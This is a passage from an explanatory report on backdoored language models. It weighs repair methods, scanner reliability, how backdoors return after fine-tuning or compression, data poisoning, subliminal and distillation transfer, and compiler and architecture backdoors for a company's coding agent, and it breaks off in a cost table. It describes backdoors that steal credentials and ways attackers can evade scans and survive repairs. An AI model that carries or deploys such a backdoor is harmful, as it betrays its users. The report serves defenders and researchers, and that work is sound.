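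The method worked less well against an attacker who planted two to four backdoors at once. Planting a new one erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors, or 36%. Unlearning the new one still left 19 of 21 with an attack success rate below 5%. A defender who knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained the model to ignore it didn't always remove the other backdoors. This cleared 52 of 60, but one that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

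How the attacker writes the poisoned examples also affects whether a backdoor survives. The team took five backdoors that had survived planting particularly well and rebuilt them with examples written by a different AI model. The rebuilt versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five.

After unlearning in which the agent was told simply to do its task, its success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. The learning rate needs care because, in two of seven combinations of trigger and payload, planting the backdoor at the team's usual rate cut success on ordinary tasks to 4% or less, while a lower rate left it at 62% in one and 77% in the other.

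#### What remains inside the model

A model can stop producing a payload and still recognise the trigger. When Huang and colleagues trained three agents to acknowledge the planted trigger and refuse its payload, all three still recognised the trigger every time.

The team also looked for traces of an original backdoor triggered by an internet address. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which output tokens each layer's activations make more likely. After the planting and unlearning, the agent responded normally to the address, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most likely tokens in some middle layers.

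This is only one illustrated example. Before the repair, the same kind of words were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless address, so they may show that the model was still checking for a trigger rather than recognising one. Either way, part of the backdoor's mechanism seems to have survived, and later fine-tuning might reconnect it to a payload, much as the payload returned in the pirate-trained Llama models.

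#### Planting harmless facts instead

The method in *BackFlush* plants ordinary science questions and answers rather than a trigger, then makes the model forget them. The forgetting step records *h*₀, the average activation in the last layer for these questions, and trains the model to turn its current activation *h* the opposite way by minimising:

*L* = 1 − cos(*h*, −*h*₀)

The loss is 2 at the start, when *h* = *h*₀, and zero when *h* points in the opposite direction. The model trains on clean examples at the same time to preserve its other abilities. Attack success rates fell to about 1% in all three models, and perplexity rose by 11% to 25%. A related method, Locphylax, which plants artificial triggers and unlearns them, left attack success rates of 13% to 27% in the same tests.

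The 1% figure needs independent confirmation. The defender trained on the same clean questions the attacker used, which the company could not do. The comparison also didn't include a model trained only on those questions, and the paper gives conflicting sizes for two of its three models.

### Smoothing, forgetting and starting a new model

Other methods need only clean data and don't plant anything. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty on sharp changes in its activations from one layer to the next, on the theory that a backdoor causes such changes. Kim and colleagues found that it cut the mean attack success rate to 5% in their Gemma model but also lowered the model's benchmark performance by 15%. In their Qwen model, the mean attack success rate was still 63% after CROW.

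SEAM, short for selective amnesia, trains a classifier on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then trains it on correct labels to restore the normal task. This suits a classifier, which has only one task to recover. A language model has many abilities, and the company could restore only those that its own data covered. The recovery stage could also bring the payload back, as retraining did in the pirate experiment.

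Distillation into a new model avoids reusing the suspect weights. The defender trains a randomly initialized model to imitate the suspect model's answers to clean prompts. Those answers should rarely contain the payload, but if some prompts contain the trigger, the answers to them will contain the payload and the new model can learn both. The self-distillation of Wang and colleagues and the imitation method in the *BackFlush* comparison don't test this idea, because both start training from the backdoored weights. Building a capable new model this way could cost nearly as much as ordinary retraining.

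### Choosing a repair for the coding agent

The results come from different backdoors and models, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Method | What the defender needs besides the weights | Attack success rate left | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Overwriting | Trigger | 0–1%, but 84–92% for code | None on average |
| Weight orthogonalisation | Trigger | 2–5% | Under 1% of benchmark performance |
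| Self-distillation | An input containing the trigger | 1% | Almost none |
| Weight mixing | Trusted copy | 27–35% | Perplexity two to three times as high |
| Learned substitute for the trigger | Part of the payload | 47–57% | Perplexity roughly doubled |
| BEEAR | Kind of payload | 30–33% | Perplexity roughly doubled |
| Neuron pruning | Kind of payload | About 3% | About 3% |
| CROW | Clean data | 5% or 63% | 15% or 4% of benchmark performance |
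| Planting and unlearning, in agents | Clean data | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 points on ordinary tasks |
| *BackFlush* | Clean data | About 1% | Perplexity 11–25% higher |

Almost all these figures come from tests with attackers who weren't expecting the repair. Wang and colleagues tested prepared attackers only against their detector, not against their removal method. An attacker who plants several backdoors, as in the work by Huang and colleagues, gains some protection without tailoring them to the defence. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could also design a backdoor that uses the model differently from the backdoors defenders are likely to plant.

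Planting and unlearning suits the company best, because it needs only clean data and has worked on agents of the same size. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a backdoor. If the repair worked as often as it did in the 40 runs, the chance of a working backdoor would fall to about 1.3%. But that estimate assumes the attacker used a backdoor like those in the experiments and didn't prepare for the repair, and the company can't check either assumption.

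## Judging whether the model is clean

To improve on the 1.3% estimate, the company needs evidence about its own agent. It can test and scan the agent before and after a repair, and each time it will most likely find nothing wrong. That result may be strong evidence that the agent is clean or almost worthless, depending on how likely the same result would be if the agent had a backdoor.

### What 100 clean trials show

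Suppose the company has found a trigger, repaired the agent and run it on 100 tasks that contain the trigger. The payload never appears. If the remaining attack success rate is *r*, the chance of a clean run of *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 trials this is 2.95%, so the company can't rule out a rate of about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean trials.

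A rate of 2% or 3% sounds low, but the agent may meet the trigger many times. The chance of at least one attack in *k* encounters is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*:

| Remaining attack success rate | 10 encounters | 50 encounters | 500 encounters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The lowest attack rate that Zhan and colleagues reached by fine-tuning was 2%. At that rate, 50 encounters with the trigger give a 64% chance of at least one attack, and one theft of credentials may be all the attacker wants. The attacker may also control the number of encounters, for example by putting the trigger in a library that the agent reads every day.

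These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running one prompt 100 times mostly tests that prompt. The false triggers that Syros and colleagues saw in one agent all came from one repository, so a tester who left that repository out would have missed them.

The calculation also requires the trigger, because tests without it don't measure the remaining rate or the chance of an attack in 50 encounters. Ordinary tasks are slightly better, since one of them might contain the trigger by accident. But if the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, then 1,000 clean tasks would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.91%.

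### What a clean scan is worth

The company doesn't know of any trigger in its agent, so it has to rely on scanners. To interpret a clean scan, it needs three numbers: the probability *p* that the agent had a backdoor before the scan, the scanner's sensitivity *s* (the share of backdoored models it catches) and its false alarm rate *f* (the share of clean models it flags). Bayes' rule then gives:

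Pr(backdoor | clean scan) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Nobody has measured how common backdoored models are, so this estimate assumes that 1% of models like the company's have a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload, a sensitivity of 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. At those rates, if 100,000 models were scanned, the scanner would miss about 122 of the 1,000 backdoored models and pass all 99,000 clean ones. The chance that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is therefore 122 in 99,122, or about 0.12%.

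That is a large improvement, but it assumes the attacker ignored the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues say an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not test this. If such training cut the scanner's sensitivity to 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the scanner would miss 800 of the 1,000 backdoored models. A clean scan would then leave a 0.8% chance of a backdoor, only slightly below the original 1%. Starting from a 10% chance, as in the repair example, a clean scan would leave 1.3% at the original sensitivity and 8.2% at the reduced one.

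If a working backdoor would cost the company $5 million, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of $50,000. A clean scan lowers that to about $6,000 if the attacker was unprepared, but only to about $40,000 if the attacker was prepared.

The sensitivity should also be measured on the kinds of backdoors the company is worried about. All 41 of those models had the same trigger and payload. The scanner caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code, but a scanner that catches only 42% of such models would do at least that well about 5% of the time. With a sensitivity of 42%, a clean scan would leave about a 0.6% chance that the model is backdoored. The scanner might do even worse on a trigger like the Harry Potter one, since the model Haselhorst and colleagues trained hardly ever wrote about Harry Potter unprompted.

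A second scanner helps to the extent that it catches backdoored models the first one misses. Suppose it catches 80% of backdoored models. If its misses are independent of the first scanner's, two clean scans reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.02%. If it catches none of the models that the first one missed, the chance stays at 0.12%. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both work best on fixed payloads, so they probably miss many of the same models, and the company shouldn't multiply their error rates.

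#### What an alarm is worth

With only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's true false alarm rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. At that rate, a clean scan would still be nearly as reassuring, leaving a 0.16% chance of a backdoor instead of 0.12%. But alarms would be unreliable. Out of the 100,000 models, the scanner would correctly flag 878 and wrongly flag about 20,400, so only 4% of alarms would be real.

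The false alarm rate could realistically be high, since Tanveer's scanner flagged all 17 clean models in its test. The company can estimate the rate more precisely by scanning models it has good reason to think are clean, but it would need to scan about 300 without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Microsoft's scanner also gives a candidate trigger with each alarm, which is easier to check than an alarm alone. The company can try the trigger on both the agent and the base model. If only the agent's behaviour changes drastically, the alarm is much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

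### Why published accuracy is too high

Researchers usually test detectors on models backdoored in a standard way. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested what happens when the attacker trains the model differently. They used two trigger recovery methods, Piccolo and DBS, and the Meta Classifier, which learns to recognise backdoored models from simple statistics of their weights, such as each layer's average and spread.

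Half of 140 models from a public benchmark were backdoored, and the three detectors caught 81%, 69% and 69% of those. The team then planted its own backdoors in a small text classifier, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger. It trained some models on the poisoned examples with the usual intensity, some much more intensively and some much less. In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both more and less intensive training made backdoors harder to detect. In the worst case, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

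The team's explanation suggests that better tuning alone would not fix the problem. Gentle training stops as soon as the backdoor works. In one case, the model's error on the real trigger was about 5.0 after gentle training, compared with 0.6 after normal training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not have recognised it. Intensive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and almost nothing near it, so a gradient search has little to follow. It also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble the examples the Meta Classifier learned from.

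These were small classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to an 8-billion-parameter agent. But a much larger programme found the same weakness. In TrojAI, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams submitted detectors and the organisers tested them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many detectors worked well on new model architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger.

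Detectors also became specialised to the contest round they were built for. When the organisers tested image detectors from three rounds on the models from each round, one team's detectors did well on their own round and poorly on the rounds before and after it. Some teams' later detectors did better on other rounds, but a high score in one round was a poor guide to performance in the next.

#### Weak backdoors and repaired models

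BAIT and several other detectors scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. That round included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran four of these detectors on 12 backdoored models that had failed to meet this standard. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and weaker backdoors aren't always harder to find. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 on weak backdoors. Still, the language-model result suggests that a clean scan may be weaker evidence after a repair than before it. An incomplete repair turns a strong backdoor into a weak one, which may be the kind the scanner is worst at finding.

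#### Clean models that look backdoored

TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts. If most cows in the training photos stand in fields, for example, an image classifier may rely on the grass to identify them, and someone who noticed could exploit the grass like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. They are real weaknesses, but not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

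In ten of the first eleven rounds, combining every team's best detector gave a lower average error than the best single detector. This supports using scanners that work on different principles, although the benefit was less consistent on models the organisers had held back.

#### The wider record

Most research on defences has tested them under easier conditions than TrojAI did. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% relied on two collections of very small images, and only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The team then ran about 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. On the largest and most realistic image collection, only one defence kept the attack success rate at 1% or less while leaving the models reasonably accurate. The others left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's accuracy.

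Language-model scanners have also done worse when tested by people other than their developers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan, which checks whether a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt more easily than a clean model would. It caught between 0% and 67% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, even though the team gave it the exact payload. The team was promoting a rival scanner, so its figures may understate ICLScan's performance, but the company should expect a similar drop from any published detection rate.

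The company can measure this drop because Hughes and colleagues released their backdoored models along with the matching clean ones. Running a scanner on a sample of both would show its sensitivity and false alarm rate on models that the scanner's developers didn't choose. If the sensitivity were 50%, a clean scan would lower a 1% probability of a backdoor only to about 0.5%.

### When a lower attack success rate misleads

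The attack success rate is the usual measure of a repair, but it counts only the payload that the tester is looking for. Suppose the payload is a command that sends credentials to one address, and the test searches for that address. After a repair, the agent might send the credentials somewhere else, refuse to fix the bug it was given, or write nonsense, and the test would count each of these as a success. Huang and colleagues found that some agents did switch from the attacker's payload to another harmful one.

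The company should therefore also check whether the agent does its job properly when the trigger is present. Let *G*₁ be the share of tasks it completes correctly with the trigger, and *G*₀ the share of the same tasks it completes correctly without it. The effect that the trigger still has is:

*D* = 1 − *G*₁/*G*₀

Suppose the agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without the trigger. With the trigger, it produces the original payload three times but solves only 48 tasks. The attack success rate is 3%, yet *D* is 40%, so the trigger still strongly affects the agent.

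A low *D* is not enough either, because an agent can fix a bug correctly and steal credentials in the same session. The company should run these tests in a sealed environment and record every command, file access and network request, so that it can judge the agent by what it did, regardless of how the command was worded.

Completely disabling one trigger may leave others working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) studies image classifiers in which substitute triggers can still set off a backdoor after the model has been trained to ignore the original. Finding the substitutes and training the model to ignore them too still left an attack success rate of over 95% for three kinds of attack on one image dataset. This training worked against a fourth kind on that dataset, but not on a harder one.

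A language model may behave differently, but Microsoft found that incomplete triggers often work. A company that repairs its model should therefore try shortened, reworded and misspelled versions of the trigger. It should then rerun the trigger search from the beginning, and run the same search on the base model for comparison.

### Whether the repaired model still works

The tester also has to measure ordinary ability, which TrojAI combined with the attack success rate in a score called fidelity. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the scores on an ordinary benchmark, then:

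fidelity = [(*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀] × (*B*₁/*B*₀)

A single score is convenient for ranking methods, but it can hide what a user most needs to know. Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and the benchmark score from 70 to 63. Its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A repair that does no damage but leaves an attack success rate of 14.5% gets the same score. A company worried about stolen credentials would much prefer the first repair, so it should look at the attack success rate and the benchmark score separately.

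The company also needs to know how the repair affects a clean model, because its agent is probably clean. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss this. In one TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, after simple weight pruning the backdoored models had 71% accuracy on ordinary images, but the clean models had only 51%. Applying that repair as a precaution would mostly have damaged clean models. The company can check for this by applying the same repair to its base model.

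Small changes in ability are hard to measure. The company should give the agent the same tasks before and after the repair and count how many results changed. If the repaired agent fails 12 tasks it used to solve and solves 5 it used to fail, the loss could still be luck, since 17 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. Somebody should also read a sample of the answers, because a benchmark that only checks whether the code runs won't detect that the explanations have become gibberish.

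### Whether the backdoor comes back

A repaired model can pass every test and still return easily to its old behaviour. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied five repair methods, all of which reduced the attack success rate to a low level. They then briefly retrained the repaired models on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label.

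The backdoor returned quickly after all five repairs. For two of the best methods, the attack success rate recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. Any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, but clean models given the same brief retraining kept a low attack success rate. The repaired models must therefore have retained something of the original backdoor.

Models that the team had repaired using the real trigger and correct labels also resisted the retraining. Min and colleagues think this is because these models' weights had moved further from the backdoored ones. The result is encouraging for a defender who knows the trigger, but the retraining used that same trigger, so it doesn't rule out that substitute triggers still work.

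An attacker may not need to retrain a repaired model to reactivate its backdoor. The same team did so by making small changes to the input image, without changing the models' weights. The first version of their method also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty to avoid this. If they hadn't tested clean models, they would have mistaken an ordinary weakness for a surviving backdoor.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes that repair training removes a backdoor almost completely only if it is aligned with the backdoor task and orthogonal to the normal one. In the two-weight example from the discussion of further training, the backdoor's gradient was (0, 3) and the normal task's was (2, 0), so a repair that changed only the second weight would meet this condition. But the company can't check whether a repair meets the condition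 for an unknown backdoor, because it can't calculate the backdoor's gradient.

Later training can undo a repair, as it did in the pirate experiment. The company plans to fine-tune the agent on its own code, so it should run its tests straight after the repair and again after the fine-tuning.

Compression can have a similar effect. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that rounding a model's weights to 8 bits, or removing a small share of them, activated backdoors that almost never worked at full precision. If the company plans to run a compressed version of the agent, it has to test that version.

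### Planting backdoors to test the procedure

Most of these checks need a trigger, which the company doesn't have for any backdoor already in its agent. It can get around this by planting backdoors of its own and seeing whether its scans and repair deal with them:

1. One engineer makes several copies of the agent, plants a different backdoor in each and keeps the triggers secret. The payloads should be harmless stand-ins for the ones the company fears, such as a request to a test server.
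2. A colleague who doesn't know the triggers scans and repairs every copy, and does the same to the base model without a planted backdoor.
3. The first engineer measures the attack success rate in each copy before and after the repair, then again after fine-tuning and compression.
4. The engineer briefly retrains the repaired copies on a few examples containing their triggers, as Min and colleagues did, and compares them with the base model given the same retraining.
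5. Another set of backdoored copies gets the same amount of ordinary clean training instead of the repair. If the backdoors disappear there too, the repair method deserves no special credit.

The engineer should work on copies because planting a backdoor changes the model and can erase the original backdoor. The engineer's backdoors are only for measuring the repair, so the colleague must not use their triggers in the repair training. If the repair itself involves planting and unlearning a backdoor, that backdoor needs its own trigger and payload.

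The number of planted backdoors limits what the company can conclude. If the repair removes all 20 planted backdoors, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To bring that limit below 5%, the company would need to plant 59 and the repair would have to remove them all. At Mada's estimate of about $30 each, planting 59 would cost less than $2,000, although repairing and testing all the copies would cost extra.

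Those limits apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and small differences can matter. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the other kinds, but removing the other kinds did not weaken the fixed-sentence ones. Even the two fixed-sentence backdoors did not affect each other equally. A company that planted only language-switching backdoors could conclude that its repair worked while a fixed-sentence backdoor remained fully active.

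*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) varies the trigger more than the payload. Its main tests use a dummy backdoor triggered by a rare word against attacks triggered by a word, a writing style or a sentence structure. But all the attacks make the model answer harmful requests, so success in these tests would not show that a dummy of this kind can stand in for a backdoor that steals credentials. The company should vary the payloads as well as the triggers. It should also vary how intensively it trains each backdoor, since Yan and colleagues found that this affects detection.

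A failed control is more informative than a successful one. If the repair leaves a planted backdoor working, the company knows its procedure fails on at least one realistic case. If the repair removes all the planted backdoors, the attacker may still have used a method the company didn't think of, or strengthened the backdoor to survive repairs. After years of TrojAI contests, Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is completely clean.

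Suppose the company initially puts the chance that the model has a backdoor at 1%, and its repair removes all 20 planted backdoors. If any real backdoor resembles the planted ones, the chance that a working backdoor remains is at most about 0.14%. If there is also a 50% chance that the attacker prepared for the repair, in which case the repair does nothing, that limit rises to about 0.57%. Planting and removing more backdoors cannot bring it below 0.5%.

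## Discarding the model and retraining from scratch

The company could stop trying to find out whether its agent is clean and replace it instead. How much safer that is depends on what the replacement shares with the old agent.

### The argument for discarding

Passing a test never proves that a model has no backdoor, and for some models no efficient test can find one. Repair may stop the payload but leave the mechanism in place, where later training could revive it. A company that keeps a suspect model is therefore relying on guesses about what the attacker did. Deleting the weights and training a new model from random weights removes the need to guess, because nothing the attacker did to the old weights can affect the new ones.

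In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested retraining from scratch on image classifiers. They planted one backdoor with poisoned data and another by editing weights, and each worked more than 90% of the time. They then replaced all the weights with random numbers and trained the networks on a different set of images. Afterwards, the triggers had no more effect on these networks than on one that had never had a backdoor. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger or the attack, and without a trusted copy of the model. In an article on Microsoft's scanner, TechForge (2026) calls discarding the primary recourse when a scan flags a model.

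The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is an argument against reusing the suspect weights. It doesn't show that the new weights will be clean. Training can be written as:

*W*(new) = Train(*D*, *A*, *r*)

Here *D* is the training data, *A* is the architecture and the rest of the code, and *r* is the set of random starting numbers. If the attacker influenced none of these, the new weights are free of the attacker's influence. But retraining with the same data and code changes only *r*.

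### Training again on the same poisoned data

Retraining from scratch doesn't protect against a backdoor if the new training data is poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each configuration. They tested a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked reliably at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

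Adding clean data didn't help much in fine-tuning either. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the team increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

A developer who wants to reuse a dataset therefore has to remove nearly all the poison. If an attacker had planted 2,500 documents of this kind, a filter would have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100, the number that failed to implant a backdoor. The documents may also be hard to recognise. Those in the more durable attack by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing, with nothing unusual in their format for a filter to catch.

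The figure of 250 comes from a simple payload in models that had no later training, so it is not a general law. Hu and colleagues tested a command-running payload through the whole training process. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, their 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as many documents, the rate was 20%. Each result comes from a single training run.

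The pattern differs for other payloads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used posts in public discussions to make models favour one answer over another. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends on the payload and the training that follows, so a developer can't treat any particular number as safe.

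### Training on the suspect model's answers

The company wants a replacement that is as good at coding as the agent. It could get one cheaply by having the agent solve thousands of tasks, then fine-tuning the base model on the solutions. This would reuse none of the suspect weights, but some traits can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

This effect is called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when a Qwen model was trained on numbers from GPT-4.1.

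A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose the student starts from weights *W*₀ and fine-tuning has already moved the teacher from *W*₀ to *W*₀ + *d*. Let *J* describe how small changes in the weights alter the outputs on some text. The two models' outputs then differ by about *Jd*. One step of training the student to match the teacher, with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. Multiplying this by *d* shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

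*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation doesn't hold.

The company's plan meets this condition exactly, because the agent is a fine-tune of the same base model.

Backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students from the same base model on 90,000 number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained no names or French. When a prompt contained a female name, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. The students never answered in French on the other prompts.

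Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text. A student that saw only the text of the number sequences needed 4.5 million of them, and its rate peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%. The company would probably have far fewer examples, so this route is a small risk for an ordinary set of coding solutions.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, and often disappeared when they changed the instructions at the start of the prompt. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model.

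Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student need not share a base model, although sharing one helped when students learned from number sequences. In that setting, 97% of runs with a shared base model gave a stronger animal preference than any control run, and the median rise was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

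A deliberate attacker can transfer preferences between model families more successfully. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma model wrote short answers to everyday questions while instructed to favour a particular person, country or religion. The team removed every visible reference to the target. GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference when trained on the answers, even after another model had reworded them all. In one version, the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found.

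#### When the prompts contain the trigger

The risk is much greater if the trigger appears in the prompts that the suspect model answers. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied a popular method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token. The student then adjusts its probabilities *p* towards the teacher's probabilities *q* by minimising:

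Σ *p*(*v*) log[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)], summed over all tokens *v*

With the trigger in 2% of prompts, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 57% for a student trained on the teacher's written answers. Removing harmful answers from the training didn't stop the backdoor from passing to the student. The student can learn the backdoor without writing the payload during training, because the trigger shifts the teacher's probabilities even on a harmless answer.

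A student model usually picks up less of a backdoor from its teacher's written answers than from its teacher's probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor that caused refusals transferred substantially through probabilities, but weakly or not at all through text. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues found that most earlier backdoors didn't reach the student, then designed one that did. Its trigger combined several words that are each common in ordinary training prompts.

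Some student models that seem to inherit a backdoor from their teacher learn it from the training prompts and answers instead. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 150 poisoned examples without a teacher. The Llama and Gemma students still learned the backdoor when the trigger came at the end of the instruction. A company that discards a model but keeps its training examples may therefore reintroduce the backdoor when it retrains.

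The company can avoid all of this by fine-tuning on its own engineers' past bug fixes. If it does use the agent's solutions, it should take only the text, check that the code does nothing that wasn't requested, and train from a different base model.

### Backdoors outside the weights

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a backdoor that survived retraining. They changed the architecture of an image classifier by adding a path from the input image to a late layer, with a detector for a small black-and-white checkerboard. In simplified form, the detector calculates:

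detector output = (amount of white) × (amount of black), within a small patch

If either colour is missing, the product is close to zero and the network works normally. A checkerboard contains both, so the detector adds a large number to the layer and disrupts the layers after it. None of this depends on learned weights, so the trigger still cut the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing after the defender had replaced every weight and trained on new images.

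The attacker couldn't know what the new weights would be, so this attack could make the classifier fail but couldn't control which wrong answer it gave. That would seriously limit an attacker who wants a coding agent to run one particular command. The model can also sometimes learn during training to cancel a detector that fires too often on ordinary images. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) nevertheless lists several designs that kept working after full retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle both images and text, by changing a shared component such as the text encoder.

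An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022) that a malicious compiler can do this after training has finished, so clean data and clean weights offer no protection. They argue that such a backdoor can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts it.

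An official, unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models whose triggers had no effect until such a compiler processed them. Four detectors found no backdoor in the models before compilation, and the attack worked every time afterwards. The attacker prepares the weights to exploit small changes that compilation makes, so a newly trained model should be safe from this attack. But a company that keeps a suspect model needs to test the compiled version.

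The chat template is the easiest of these to carry over by accident. If the company trained a new model but copied the old agent's template, a backdoor in the template would still work. The company should get the architecture code and the template from the base model's developer, and its compiler from an official source.

### Options short of a full restart

A developer with saved checkpoints can go back to one saved before the model was trained on any poison. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor starts to work once the model has been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents. If 250 were spread evenly through the data, a checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100, which was too few in their experiments. Continuing on the same data would add the other 150, so the developer first has to find and remove the poison or replace the remaining data.

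Few users can go back like this, because most developers publish only finished models. The company's nearest equivalent is to return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning with its own data. This removes everything the uploader did, but not a backdoor that was already in the base model. The fine-tuning could also activate such a backdoor, as it did for Hu and colleagues.

Switching to another supplier's model also replaces the base model. The new model's risk isn't completely independent of the old one's, because suppliers collect text from the same public web and may have picked up the same poisoned documents. If the new model is available only as a web service, the company can no longer examine the weights of the model it uses.

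| Source of the backdoor | Fine-tune the base again | Pretrain again on the same data | Use another supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader's changes to the weights | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Removes it unless reused | Removes it unless reused | Removes it unless the supplier used them |
| Poisoned pretraining text | Leaves it | Plants it again | May have the same poison |
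| Architecture | Leaves it if the base has it | Leaves it | Removes it unless the design is shared |
| Chat template | Removes it unless reused | Removes it unless reused | Removes it |
| Malicious compiler | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it if the company runs the model itself |

### What each option costs

Training takes roughly 6 × (parameters) × (tokens) arithmetic operations. The estimates below assume that a rented processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, and that a coding session is 20,000 tokens long. Prices vary, so a company should substitute its own.

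| Job | Tokens processed | Processor-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tune 8 billion parameters on 5,000 coding sessions, three passes | 0.3 billion | 10 | $25 |
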